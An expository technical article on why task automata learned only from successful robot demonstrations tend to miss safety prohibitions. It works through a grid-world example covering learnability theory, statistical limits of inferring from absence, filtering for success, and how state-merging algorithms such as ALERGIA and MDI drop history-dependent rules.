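# Missing safety constraints in task automata learned only from successful demonstrations

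## Task automata, goals and prohibitions

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the events of an episode in order and ends in a state that marks the task as done or not done. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning use these machines for tasks in which order matters, such as picking up coffee and then going to the office. An engineer can write the automaton by hand. If nobody can or will, an algorithm can infer it from demonstrations, which are records of a person or robot doing the task.

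Task automata inferred only from successful demonstrations tend to capture the task's goal but miss its prohibitions. The demonstrator breaks no rules in a successful episode, so the demonstrations never show a violation or its consequences. An agent that plans with such an automaton can take a route the demonstrator would have refused, and the episode will still count as a success under the automaton.

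For example, *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that moves north, south, east or west in a small grid world where some tiles are coloured. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot must reach a charger, never touch lava, and, if it has stepped in water, visit a drying tile before it charges. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) adds a wind that pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 whatever move it chooses, so even a careful robot sometimes gets wet.

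### Events, traces and automata

The automaton reads events, not the robot's coordinates. Events are symbols for whatever matters to the task at one step, which here are lava, water, drying and charger. A labelling function produces them from the state of the world. Given the robot's cell, it returns "water" if the tile is blue and nothing if the tile is plain. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general function that takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of all propositions true at that moment. In the grid world, one symbol at a time is enough.

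A trace is the finite sequence of events from one episode. If a robot crosses nine plain tiles, slips into water, walks to a drying tile and goes on to a charger, its trace is water, drying, charger. Leaving out everything else about the walk keeps automata small, but it also means that no automaton can forbid something for which the labelling function has no symbol. Real detectors also make mistakes. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect event detection, and that detection errors lead them to learn the wrong machine.

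The automaton itself is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where

- Q is a finite set of states,
- Σ is the alphabet, the finite set of possible events,
- δ : Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and event,
- q₀ is the initial state, and
- F ⊆ Q is the set of accepting states.

A trace σ₁σ₂…σₙ induces a run q₀, q₁, …, qₙ, where each qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ). The automaton accepts the trace if the last state, qₙ, is in F, and its language is the set of all traces it accepts. The automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the event determine the next state, so every trace has exactly one run. It is also finite, which limits what it can keep track of. It can represent a rule against entering the water a third time, but not a rule against entering the water more often than one has dried off, because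 that requires a count with no upper bound.

Suppose the episode ends when the robot first charges. Then the correct automaton for the grid world needs four states.

*Start* is the initial state, in which the robot is dry and has not charged. The event charger leads from *Start* to *Charged*, water leads to *Wet*, and lava leads to *Reject*. A drying tile leaves the automaton in *Start*.

*Wet* means that the robot has touched water and has not dried off since. From this state, a drying tile leads back to Start, more water changes nothing, and either lava or a charger leads to Reject.

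*Charged* is the only accepting state. The episode is over.

*Reject* is a non-accepting state, and every event from it loops back to it. Once a run reaches *Reject*, nothing the robot does will produce an accepted trace.

Three short traces show how the machine works. All three are among the labelled examples that *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) lists for this world.

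| Trace | Run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| water, drying, charger | Start, Wet, Start, Charged | accepted |
| water, lava, charger | Start, Wet, Reject, Reject | not accepted: the robot touched lava |
| water, charger | Start, Wet, Reject | not accepted: the robot charged while wet |

The automaton also does not accept the trace water, drying, because its run ends in Start, but the robot has done nothing wrong and can still walk to a charger. Parac and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trace. A goal trace ends in the accepting state, a dead-end trace ends in the rejecting state, which signifies unrecoverable failure, and an incomplete trace ends in neither.

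If the episode continues after the first charge, Charged needs its own outgoing transitions. Lava leads to Reject, and water leads to a fifth state, accepting but wet, from which a second visit to a charger leads to Reject. Diagrams often omit harmless transitions. In the diagrams of the 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a missing arrow as a loop back to the same state. This is convenient, but it makes permission the default, so if the arrow for lava is left out, stepping on lava doesn't change the state.

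### Goals and prohibitions

The difference between an incomplete trace and a dead end reflects the difference between goals, which require something to happen, and prohibitions, which forbid some event or order of events. Computer scientists call these liveness and safety requirements respectively. A classical result shows that any requirement written in temporal logic (a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next") can be divided into a liveness part and a safety part. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) bases its method on this division.

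A finite trace can show that a robot has violated a prohibition, but not that it will never reach its goal. A robot that has not reached the charger may still do so later, whereas one that has touched lava cannot undo it. *RECREG* (2026) uses the standard definition of a safety property, in which every violation has a bad prefix, a finite sequence that no continuation can repair. The safety property is regular if a DFA can recognise exactly its bad prefixes. In the grid world, the trace "water, charger" is a bad prefix, but "water" alone is not.

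The reject state is a non-accepting state that a run enters as soon as its trace becomes a bad prefix and can never leave. A task automaton therefore represents a prohibition as a transition into the reject state. If that transition is absent, the automaton does not contain the prohibition, even if its designer intended it to.

Manganaris and colleagues use the same fact to extract prohibitions from a finished automaton. Their procedure finds the non-accepting states from which no path leads to acceptance, collects the transitions into them, and negates the conditions on those transitions. In the grid world, this gives "not lava" for the state Start and "not lava and not charger" for the state Wet. The procedure then extracts the subgoals from the remaining transitions. In this example, they are the charger while the robot is dry and the drying tile while it is wet.

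Lava is on the list in both states, so the ban on it is an unconditional prohibition, one that forbids an event at any time. The ban on charging appears only in Wet, so it is a history-dependent prohibition, one that forbids an event only after certain others. Charging is also the event that completes the task. No list of banned tiles can express this rule, because the robot should go to the charger when dry but not when wet.

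The two kinds differ in what they ask of the machine. The bare goal of reaching a charger needs two states, Start and Charged. Adding the lava rule brings in Reject and an arrow to it. Adding the drying rule requires a new state, Wet, whose only purpose is to record something that happened earlier. As a formula, the drying rule of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues in the 2017 paper is

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)),

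where H means "at every step so far", P means "at least once in the past" and S means "since". In words: whenever the robot stood on a charger after having been in water at some point, it had stayed out of the water since its last visit to a drying tile. The lava rule is just H(¬red).

A prohibition can depend on history without requiring a long memory. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while sparing the coral. Its example of a safety rule is that the vehicle must always leave coral within one step, so it may touch coral for one step but not for two steps in a row. Checking this rule requires remembering only the previous step.

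Since the goal and the prohibitions must all hold, the language of the whole task is the intersection of the languages of its parts. Each prohibition removes traces from that language, so an automaton that lacks one accepts everything the correct automaton accepts, plus some forbidden traces. The 2021 paper draws the grid-world automaton with and without the drying rule, side by side. Both versions give the same result for lava, for a robot that stays dry, and for one that gets wet and dries off. They differ only on traces such as "water, charger", where the robot goes from water to the charger without drying off in between.

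### From acceptance to reward

An automaton that accepts or rejects traces can also supply the reward for an agent that plans or learns by trial and error. The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for an accepted trace and 0 for any other. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, but this reward also depends on earlier steps in the trace. For example, a robot that reaches the charger dry gets 1, while a robot that reaches the same tile wet gets 0.

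The remedy is to let the agent choose actions based on a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton. When the agent takes an action a, the world moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The labelling function turns that step into an event, and the automaton moves to δ(q, event). The probability of reaching the pair (s′, q′) is therefore p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, event), and zero otherwise. The agent receives its reward of 1 when the automaton enters an accepting state. Using pairs makes the reward Markovian again, because they distinguish "on the charger's doorstep, dry" from "on the charger's doorstep, wet", so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

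Toro Icarte and colleagues developed this idea as reward machines, finite-state machines that output rewards as they change state. In their office example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it to an office. The building also contains decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Breaking one moves the machine to a terminal state, which ends the episode with no reward and no separate penalty. The agent avoids the decorations only because the machine includes this transition, which would make it lose the coffee reward.

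Some methods enforce prohibitions more directly. Manganaris and colleagues' agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future safety, then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose safety estimate exceeds a threshold. But the safety signal comes from transitions into dead-end states, so here too a prohibition affects behaviour only if it is in the automaton.

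### Why the data are demonstrations, and mostly successful ones

Engineers do not simply write the automaton down because, according to Watanabe and colleagues, complete specifications of complex tasks are often unavailable or too hard for non-experts to provide. A marine scientist can steer a vehicle around a reef without being able to state the mission in temporal logic. Plain-language descriptions also leave things out. In the 2024 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues imagine a person who tells the robot to avoid lava and recharge but forgets to mention drying off. Someone demonstrating the task follows all the rules, including those they would not think to mention.

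Researchers could instead infer a numerical reward from the demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does. The argument for automata is that they record the relevant history explicitly, that separately learned rules can be combined by intersection, and that a rule keeps its meaning when the surroundings change. The 2017 paper illustrates the last point with a version of the grid without water. An agent maximising a reward learned from demonstrations avoided the lava and reached a charger. After one charging tile was removed, the path with the highest return ran through the lava, although the reward and discount factor were the same. This is one constructed example, so it does not show how often learned rewards fail. An automaton with a lava transition would have ruled out that path in either grid, but one without it would have lacked the prohibition in both.

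Such learning often targets the goal from the outset. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024), for instance, aims to learn a DFA that captures the valid sequences of subgoals shown by experts. The meaning of "demonstration" varies. Watanabe and colleagues define a demonstration as a trace in the language of the true task. The 2024 paper allows for demonstrators who accidentally break a rule or whose episode is still under way. The demonstrations discussed from here on are successful ones, meaning traces from episodes in which the demonstrator completed the task and broke no rule.

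*LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to do the work of a task automaton and assumes that only positive demonstrations are available. It gives two reasons for not using failures as well. There are far more ways to do a task wrongly than rightly, and in a setting such as assistance in a hospital, demonstrating the wrong way involves "risks that cannot be taken". For example, a robot might have to mishandle a patient to provide a demonstration of mishandling.

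Hospital records miss many accidents. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems contained harm events already identified among hospitalised Medicare patients. Half were missing. In many cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. The review concerns human care, not robots, but a learner trained on records like these would see some harmful episodes recorded as ordinary ones, which is worse than having too few examples of failure.

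Difficult situations are rare in driving data. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs for unusual and challenging situations. An automated filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. Most of these situations, such as a flock of birds in the road, presumably ended well. Crashes are even rarer. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), even SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, recorded only hundreds of crashes, compared with thousands of near-crashes.

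Robots in laboratories fail all the time, so data on failures is scarce largely because people don't keep it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for robot manipulation, finds that most datasets are strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, and that failed attempts are frequently discarded or only coarsely labelled. This is beginning to change. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 robot trajectories across 85 tasks, of which 85,969 (69%) are failures. About 29,500 trajectories have annotations for individual events, which is the level of detail an automaton would need. Even so, a failure label records that the robot did not succeed. If a gripper drops a cup, the label may not show whether it also did something forbidden.

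## What successful demonstrations can show about prohibitions

The smallest possible task automaton has one accepting state, and every event loops back to it. It accepts every trace, so it fits any set of successful demonstrations, although it contains neither the goal nor any prohibition. A learner that searches only for a concise model consistent with the demonstrations can always return this automaton. For this reason, *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) calls learning from positive examples alone an ill-posed problem.

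Suppose that five demonstrators in the grid world walk straight to a charger, and a sixth slips into the water, dries off and then charges. At least five automata fit these six traces: the one-state automaton, one that only requires a charger, one that adds the lava rule but not the drying rule, the correct automaton, and one that accepts only "charger" and "water, drying, charger". A successful trace can rule out an automaton only if the automaton rejects it, so more successes can rule out an automaton that is too strict but not one that is too lax.

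### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, without further assumptions, successful demonstrations may never settle what is prohibited, however many there are and whatever algorithm the learner uses. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the argument with three definitions, given here for traces instead of sentences.

- A *text* for a language is an infinite sequence that contains every trace in the language at least once, in any order and with any repetitions, and contains no other traces.
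- A *learner* is any function that takes the traces seen so far and returns a guess at the language.
- A learner *identifies a class of languages in the limit* if, for every language in the class and every text for it, the guesses are correct from some finite point onwards and never change again.

Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify in the limit, from text, a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Gold's version assumes that a program can generate the text and that the learner names a language by giving a program that lists its members. Johnson shows that the core of the argument needs neither assumption and works for any class that contains an infinite chain of languages L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, each strictly larger than the one before, together with their union L∞.

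Prohibitions can form such a chain. Let L₁ be the task of reaching a charger while entering the water at most once, L₂ the same task with a limit of two entries, and so on, and let L∞ be the task with no limit. Every trace is finite and so includes only finitely many entries into the water. L∞ is therefore the union of all the tasks in the chain.

Suppose an adversary chooses the demonstrations. It shows traces from L₁ until the learner guesses L₁. If the learner never does, the adversary continues forever, and the learner has failed on a text for L₁. Once the learner guesses L₁, the adversary adds traces with two water events until the learner guesses L₂, then adds traces with three, and so on, making sure that every trace eventually appears. The learner then fails in one of three ways. If it keeps raising its guess forever, it never settles, although the text is a text for L∞. If it stops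 at some limit n, the adversary stays with L₍ₙ₊₁₎ and the guess remains too strict. If it jumps to "no limit" while the adversary is still showing traces from some Lₙ, the adversary stays with Lₙ, and no later demonstration contradicts the learner's mistake.

The theorem applies to the regular languages, the ones that DFAs recognise, because they include every finite language and some infinite ones. A tree-shaped DFA can accept exactly the traces in any finite list, and the one-state automaton accepts an infinite language. Each Lₙ in the water example is also regular, because its limit is fixed.

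The theorem also applies to learners with built-in preferences, as Johnson argues against philosophers and psychologists who thought that a bias towards simple or general hypotheses would escape it. A smaller class of languages can escape it. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a class is identifiable from text exactly when each language L in it has a finite set of telltale members such that no language in the class that contains all of them is a proper subset of L. Any finite class meets this condition. With four states and four events there are only 4¹⁶ × 2⁴ automata, about 69 billion, so a learner who knows that four states suffice can in principle identify the correct one by preferring smaller languages until the data require a larger one.

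But this result still relies on a text, which eventually contains every permitted trace, and demonstrations are not guaranteed to do the same. For example, a robot that is already dry is allowed to visit a drying tile before it charges, but a sensible demonstrator will never make that detour. If "drying, charger" never appears, a learner biased toward smaller languages will always treat it as forbidden.

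Labelled violations, unlike successful demonstrations, can reveal that a learner's guess permits too much. For a class made up of all finite languages and one infinite language, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the strategy of guessing the infinite language until a negative example appears, after which only finite languages remain. Similarly, in the water chain, a learner can guess "no limit" until it sees a rejected trace with, say, four water events, which leaves only the limits one, two and three.

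Researchers have also studied easier goals that learners can reach from positive examples. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) considers learners that may offer several candidates at once. Two candidates are enough for the water rules (the lowest limit consistent with the data and no limit at all), but a robot at the water's edge would still have to choose between them. The same paper cites a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for every countable collection of languages, a learner can produce new members of the language without identifying it. A robot could likewise obey an unknown water limit by always staying dry, but it would give up every permitted shortcut through water. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues get positive results by adding computation traces of the accepting machine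 to the examples. Demonstrators cannot provide these traces, because the machine is what the learner is trying to find.

### Random demonstrations

In Gold's proof, an adversary chooses the data, but nobody collects demonstrations that way. Clark and Thollard, in *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples*, reject Gold's framework for practical purposes because it requires the learner to succeed even on data chosen to mislead it and gives no guarantee after any finite amount of data. The usual alternative is to assume that a fixed random process produces the traces independently.

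The natural choice of process is a probabilistic automaton, which at each state either emits an event and moves on or ends the trace, with probabilities that sum to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a run gives the probability of the trace. Under this assumption, the identification that the negative result rules out becomes possible. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) gave algorithms that identify the structure of the smallest such automaton. *Identification in the Limit with Probability One of Stochastic Deterministic Finite Automata* (de la Higuera and Thollard, 2000) added a method for recovering the probabilities. "With probability one" means that the samples on which the method never converges have total probability zero. *Learning Classes of Probabilistic Automata* (Denis and Esposito, 2004) extended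 identifiability to automata that need not be deterministic.

Convergence can be slow. de la Higuera and Oncina (2004), in *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata*, proved that a polynomial quantity of data does not suffice for exact identification. Clark and Thollard settle for an approximate answer and give explicit sample sizes. Their algorithm starts from one state and adds a transition only after at least m₀ sampled traces have used it, where

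m₀ = (8/μ²) log(48n|Σ|(n|Σ| + 2)/(μδ)).

Here n is the number of states, |Σ| the number of events, δ the permitted chance of failure, and μ a measure of how different the futures of any two states are. Each round draws N = 2n|Σ|m₀/ε fresh traces, where ε is the share of the demonstrator's behaviour that the result may miss. For three states, four events, μ = 0.1 and δ = ε = 0.05, m₀ is about 11,400 and N about 5.5 million, with up to 14 rounds. Nobody has millions of demonstrations of a robot charging itself, but these sample sizes come from worst-case guarantees, and a real learner may do well with far fewer.

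The probabilistic automaton describes what the demonstrator does, which is a deeper problem that more data would not solve. Clark and Thollard's definition requires every state to have some chance of reaching the end of a trace that the automaton can generate. A reject state has no such chance, so a model of successful behaviour cannot contain one. The lava rule can be represented only as a transition with probability zero, but the transition for visiting a drying tile while dry also has probability zero.

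Clark and Thollard recover the language from the distribution by assuming that a trace has positive probability if and only if it belongs to the target language. For demonstrations, this would require a demonstrator who occasionally does everything the rules permit. Real demonstrators also leave things undone for other reasons, as three traces with a count of zero show. Demonstrators avoid "lava, charger" because it is forbidden and "drying, charger" because the detour is pointless. The trace "water, drying, water, drying, charger" breaks no rule and may be missing simply because the wind never pushed anybody into the water twice.

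Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, discuss how children learn which sentences are ungrammatical without hearing corrections. They observe that if two languages could produce the same distribution of examples, no learner can tell them apart, even with an oracle that reveals the exact probability of every sentence. The same limit applies to demonstrations. A demonstrator who habitually dries off before charging can produce exactly the same traces as one who does it because charging while wet is forbidden. The agent needs to know whether the prohibition exists, but it cannot tell from these traces.

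Testing the automaton on new successful demonstrations will not reveal a missing prohibition either. Clark and Thollard note that when forbidden strings have zero weight, the hypothesis that accepts everything has zero error. If an engineer holds back a fifth of the demonstrations for validation, the one-state automaton that accepts everything will score 100% on them.

### How much an absence proves

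Clark and Lappin divide the inference from absence into two steps, from "never observed" to "improbable" and from "improbable" to "not allowed". The first step is ordinary statistics. If an event occurs in a fraction p of a demonstrator's episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that n demonstrations all lack the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

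| Demonstrations without the event | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Five clean demonstrations are compatible with a demonstrator who performs the action nearly half the time. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, and it never reaches zero. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demonstrations.

Successful demonstrations give weaker evidence about history-dependent prohibitions, because most demonstrations never reach a state where the prohibition applies. Suppose each route passes one spot where the wind can push the robot into the water, with the probability of 1/32 from the earlier example. About three of 100 demonstrations will then include a slip, and only those three can show whether a wet robot dries off before charging. If it does so in all three, the upper bound on the rate of charging while wet is 63% rather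 than 3%. With five demonstrations, there is an 85% chance that the robot never gets wet, in which case the data contain no evidence about the drying rule.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. Ten runs by the same person on the same map may provide little more evidence than one. Many permitted events are also rare. *indirect negative evidence* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, discusses Charles Yang's argument that rarity makes the whole approach fail in language. Word and phrase frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and many are very rare, so a learner can hardly distinguish a rare form from an impossible one.

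The second step, from improbable to not allowed, needs an assumption about how often permitted events happen. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) presents a learner for the case in which one can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in a given language. If an engineer knew that every permitted event occurs in at least 5% of episodes, 59 demonstrations without a given event would be enough to call it forbidden at the 95% level. Wind can guarantee a minimum rate of accidental slips into water, but nothing guarantees one for things that demonstrators do only by choice.

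### The size principle

Bayesian learners can infer more from the absence of a trace by making a stronger assumption. Suppose demonstrations are drawn uniformly and independently from a finite set of permitted traces. If a hypothesis permits k traces, each has probability 1/k, and n demonstrations consistent with the hypothesis have probability (1/k)ⁿ. A stricter hypothesis that still permits them has a smaller k, so it gives them a higher probability. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle.

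A rule that excludes half of the otherwise permitted traces doubles the probability of each remaining one. Each demonstration that obeys the rule therefore doubles the odds in favour of it, and five multiply them by 32. A learner that started with odds of 1 to 10 would end at about 3 to 1 in favour. Demonstrations give much less support to rules against rarer behaviour. If a rule excludes only 1% of traces, 100 demonstrations that obey it multiply its odds by only 2.7.

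In the grid world, if only lava is forbidden, there are 15 traces of at most four events that end at the first charger. The drying rule excludes seven of them and leaves eight. As the length limit grows, the excluded share approaches one half. Under this assumption, with the limit at four, each demonstration favours the drying rule by a factor of 15/8, so five favour it by a factor of about 23.

Suppose all five demonstrations are "charger". The size principle still multiplies the odds of the drying rule by 23, although no robot got wet and the rule therefore never applied. It also supports false rules, such as a ban on ever touching drying tiles. That ban would allow only four of the 15 traces, so the same demonstrations multiply its odds by 742. A rule that permits only "charger" gets the most support.

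These absurd results come from the sampling assumption, which doesn't fit the data. If demonstrators sampled evenly from the eight traces that the true rules permit, the probability of five direct trips in a row would be 1 in 32,768. Demonstrators prefer short routes. One who stays dry and heads for the nearest charger will produce the trace "charger" with the same probability whether or not the drying rule exists, so each such trace should leave the odds unchanged. How much a clean demonstration shows about a rule depends on what the demonstrator would have done without it, and in particular on how tempting the forbidden shortcut was.

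People seem to take the source of the data into account. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016), adults learned an artificial language of three-word sentences with four verbs. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in a second order, which two of the other three verbs allowed. All participants received the same sentences and the same information about which were grammatical. Some learned by classifying sentences and receiving feedback. Others were told that the grammatical sentences came from an adult speaker of the language and the ungrammatical ones from a child. Those told about the speakers overwhelmingly judged the missing combination ungrammatical, while most of those who learned by classifying accepted it.

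The absence of a pattern from the data can be good evidence that it is prohibited if the learner makes a sound assumption about how the data were produced. Regier and Gahl (2004) showed that a simple Bayesian learner could acquire a piece of syntactic knowledge that other researchers had thought innate, because it was sensitive to patterns missing from its input. Absence is weaker evidence of a prohibition in task demonstrations, because a fluent speaker has reason to use most of the constructions a language offers, while someone who wants a charged robot has reason to use very few of the permitted ways to get one.

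### Selection for success

So far the demonstrations have fairly represented how the demonstrator behaves. Datasets of successes often don't, because somebody has removed the failures. Suppose a team records 1,000 episodes, and the robot gets wet in 30 of them. In 20 of those, the operator dries it before it charges. In the other ten, the operator forgets, the robot charges while wet, and the team discards the episode as a failure. The robot gets wet in 20 of the remaining 990 episodes, and the operator dries it before it charges in all 20.

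A learner that applied the formula for unseen events to those 20 episodes would calculate, with 95% confidence, that operators charge a wet robot at most 14% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the edited file, which contains no violations because they were all removed. If operators had charged a wet robot 25 times out of 30, the file would still contain no violations, though it would have fewer episodes with wet robots.

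The ten discarded traces were the only ones that could have exposed the rule. Each contained "water, charger" and a verdict of failure, which a learner needs to draw a transition from *Wet* to *Reject*. Even without individual verdicts, comparing the full log with the edited one would have been informative, because wet charging appears only in the full log, and those episodes would have passed the filter if it had been permitted. Anyone who can remove rule-breaking episodes must have some way of recognising them, so the team had information about the prohibition when it deleted the evidence.

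A filter that checks only whether the robot reached the charger would instead keep the ten violations and label them as successes.

Filtering for success can also remove episodes in which the demonstrator broke no rule. Suppose the only charger lies beyond a strip of lava, and the operator looks for another way round, finds none and gives up. The team discards the episode because the task wasn't completed. But the operator's decision to give up rather than cross is better evidence that crossing lava is prohibited than any number of trips across a map where the lava was never in the way.

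## How automaton learning algorithms drop prohibitions

Many automata fit the same successful demonstrations, so a learning algorithm needs another criterion to choose between them. Most algorithms favour automata with few states, which are easier to read and accept more than the exact traces in the data. This criterion puts history-dependent prohibitions particularly at risk. In the grid world, an algorithm that favours fewer states can remove *Wet*, which also removes the drying rule.

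### State merging on two traces

State merging starts from an automaton that accepts only the demonstrations and simplifies it step by step. Suppose there are two demonstrations, "charger" and "water, drying, charger". The learner first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace:

- *Start*, before any event,
- *Charged-1*, after "charger",
- *Wet*, after "water",
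- *Dried*, after "water, drying", and
- *Charged-2*, after "water, drying, charger".

Only *Charged-1* and *Charged-2* are accepting states, and the tree has no reject state. It has no transition for lava, for visiting a drying tile while dry, or for charging while wet, because neither demonstration includes these events.

The learner then looks for pairs of states that it can merge. A merged state keeps the transitions of both originals. If it has two transitions for the same event, the learner merges their destinations too, to keep the automaton deterministic.

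Suppose the learner merges *Wet* with *Start*. In the tree, water leads from *Start* to *Wet*, so after the merge it leads from *Start* to *Start*. *Start* keeps its charger transition and gains *Wet*'s drying transition. The trace "water, charger" therefore runs from *Start* to *Start* to *Charged-1*, and the automaton accepts it. The automaton no longer enforces the drying rule, even though every event in the rule appears in the demonstrations.

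Merging *Dried* with *Start* instead makes the drying tile lead from *Wet* back to *Start* and combines the two charged states into one. The resulting automaton has three states and accepts "charger" after any number of "water, drying" pairs. It rejects "water, charger" because *Wet* has no charger transition. This is close to the correct automaton, but it also rejects some harmless traces, such as "drying, charger".

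A merge can add traces to the language but never remove any, because every path through the old automaton still exists in the new one. The prefix tree in effect prohibits everything except the demonstrations, so the final automaton prohibits only what no merge has allowed. If the learner accepted every possible merge, it would end with a single state that loops on water, drying and charger, and so accepts any trace made up of those three events.

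The order of merging also matters. In the standard procedure, which Watanabe and colleagues set out in pseudocode, the learner keeps a set of settled states, initially just *Start*, and considers only their immediate successors. Each successor either merges with a settled state or becomes settled itself, after which the learner considers its successors too. The learner considers *Wet* before *Dried*, so it decides on the merge that destroys the drying rule before it reaches the merge that preserves it.

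### How learners decide whether to merge

With only successful demonstrations, no labelled violation can block a bad merge. Learners of probabilistic automata rely on frequencies instead. ALERGIA, an algorithm that Carrasco and Oncina developed in the 1990s, tests whether two states have similar futures. Suppose n₁ traces pass through one state and f₁ of them continue with a given event, while the corresponding numbers for the other state are n₂ and f₂. In its usual form, the test treats the states as compatible if

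|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| ≤ √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

for every event, with the same test for ending the trace and for the states that follow. The parameter α is a significance level. At α = 0.05, the square root involving α is about 1.36.

In the example, two traces pass through *Start* and one passes through *Wet*, so the right-hand side is 2.32. Two frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so ALERGIA merges the states. It merges all the others for the same reason, leaving a single state.

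With 100 demonstrations, three of which include a slip into water followed by drying off, the right-hand side falls to 0.92. The robot goes to a drying tile in all three cases from *Wet* and in none of the 100 from *Start*. The difference of 1 exceeds the right-hand side, so ALERGIA keeps the states separate and retains the drying rule. With only two slips, the right-hand side would have been 1.10, and ALERGIA would have merged the states and lost the rule. Three slips is about the expected number with the earlier wind probability of 1/32 and one exposed spot per route, so whether ALERGIA keeps the rule would depend largely on chance.

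Another common algorithm, minimal divergence inference (MDI), weighs how much a merge worsens the automaton's fit to the data against how many states it removes. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the automaton gives each trace a probability equal to its frequency in the data and grows as the probabilities and frequencies differ more. In its standard form, MDI divides the increase in divergence by the number of states removed and accepts the merge if the result is below a threshold.

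The prefix tree gives each of the two example traces a probability of 1/2. After *Wet* merges with *Start*, three events leave the merged state equally often. "Charger" then has a probability of 1/3, and "water, drying, charger" has 1/3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/9. The divergence rises from zero to

½ ln((1/2)/(1/3)) + ½ ln((1/2)/(1/9)) ≈ 0.95,

and the merge saves one state. Merging *Dried* with *Start* raises the divergence by only 0.26 and saves two states, which is 0.13 per state. Provided the learner never merges an accepting state with a non-accepting one, a threshold of 0.5 therefore keeps the drying rule, and a threshold of 1 loses it.

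A threshold that works for one dataset can fail for another. In the set of 100 demonstrations with three slips, merging *Wet* with *Start* raises the divergence by 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 now allows the merge, and the rule is lost. The divergence weights each trace by its share of the data, and wet episodes are only 3% of the total. Collecting 10,000 demonstrations with 300 slips would not help, because the shares would be the same. Unlike MDI with a fixed threshold, ALERGIA's test becomes stricter as the data grow.

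### The merge-parameter experiment

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (2021), observed the drying rule being lost in practice. They used an MDI-based learner from the flexfringe library and five demonstrations of the grid world from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. In the version they used, plain tiles count as a separate event and the drying tile is a carpet. A merge parameter controls how readily the learner merges states, and higher values give smaller automata.

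With the parameter at 0.4, the learner produced a nine-state automaton. Every accepted trace had to end at a charger, and a robot that got wet had to visit the carpet before the charger. With the parameter at 4, the same five demonstrations produced a two-state automaton that only requires the robot to reach a charger. Its initial state loops on plain tiles with probability 0.57, on water with 0.17 and on carpet with 0.14, and moves to the accepting state on a charger with 0.12. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the loss of the carpet rule to the algorithm minimising the automaton's size. They describe the choice of parameter as an open problem, including in the extended version of January 2026.

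This example shows that an ordinary tuning decision can remove a prohibition without any change in the data. It covers only one set of demonstrations at two settings, so it doesn't show how often the rule disappears, or at what value between 0.4 and 4. Testing on further successes would favour the wrong value, because the two-state automaton accepts every success in which a robot crosses plain tiles, water and carpet and then charges, while the nine-state automaton rejects some of them.

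Watanabe and colleagues suggest that engineers tuning the parameter can inspect the learned automaton, because it is small enough to read. Someone who knows the drying rule would notice at once that water changes nothing in the two-state version, but an engineer who is learning the task from demonstrations because nobody has written down the rules might see nothing wrong.

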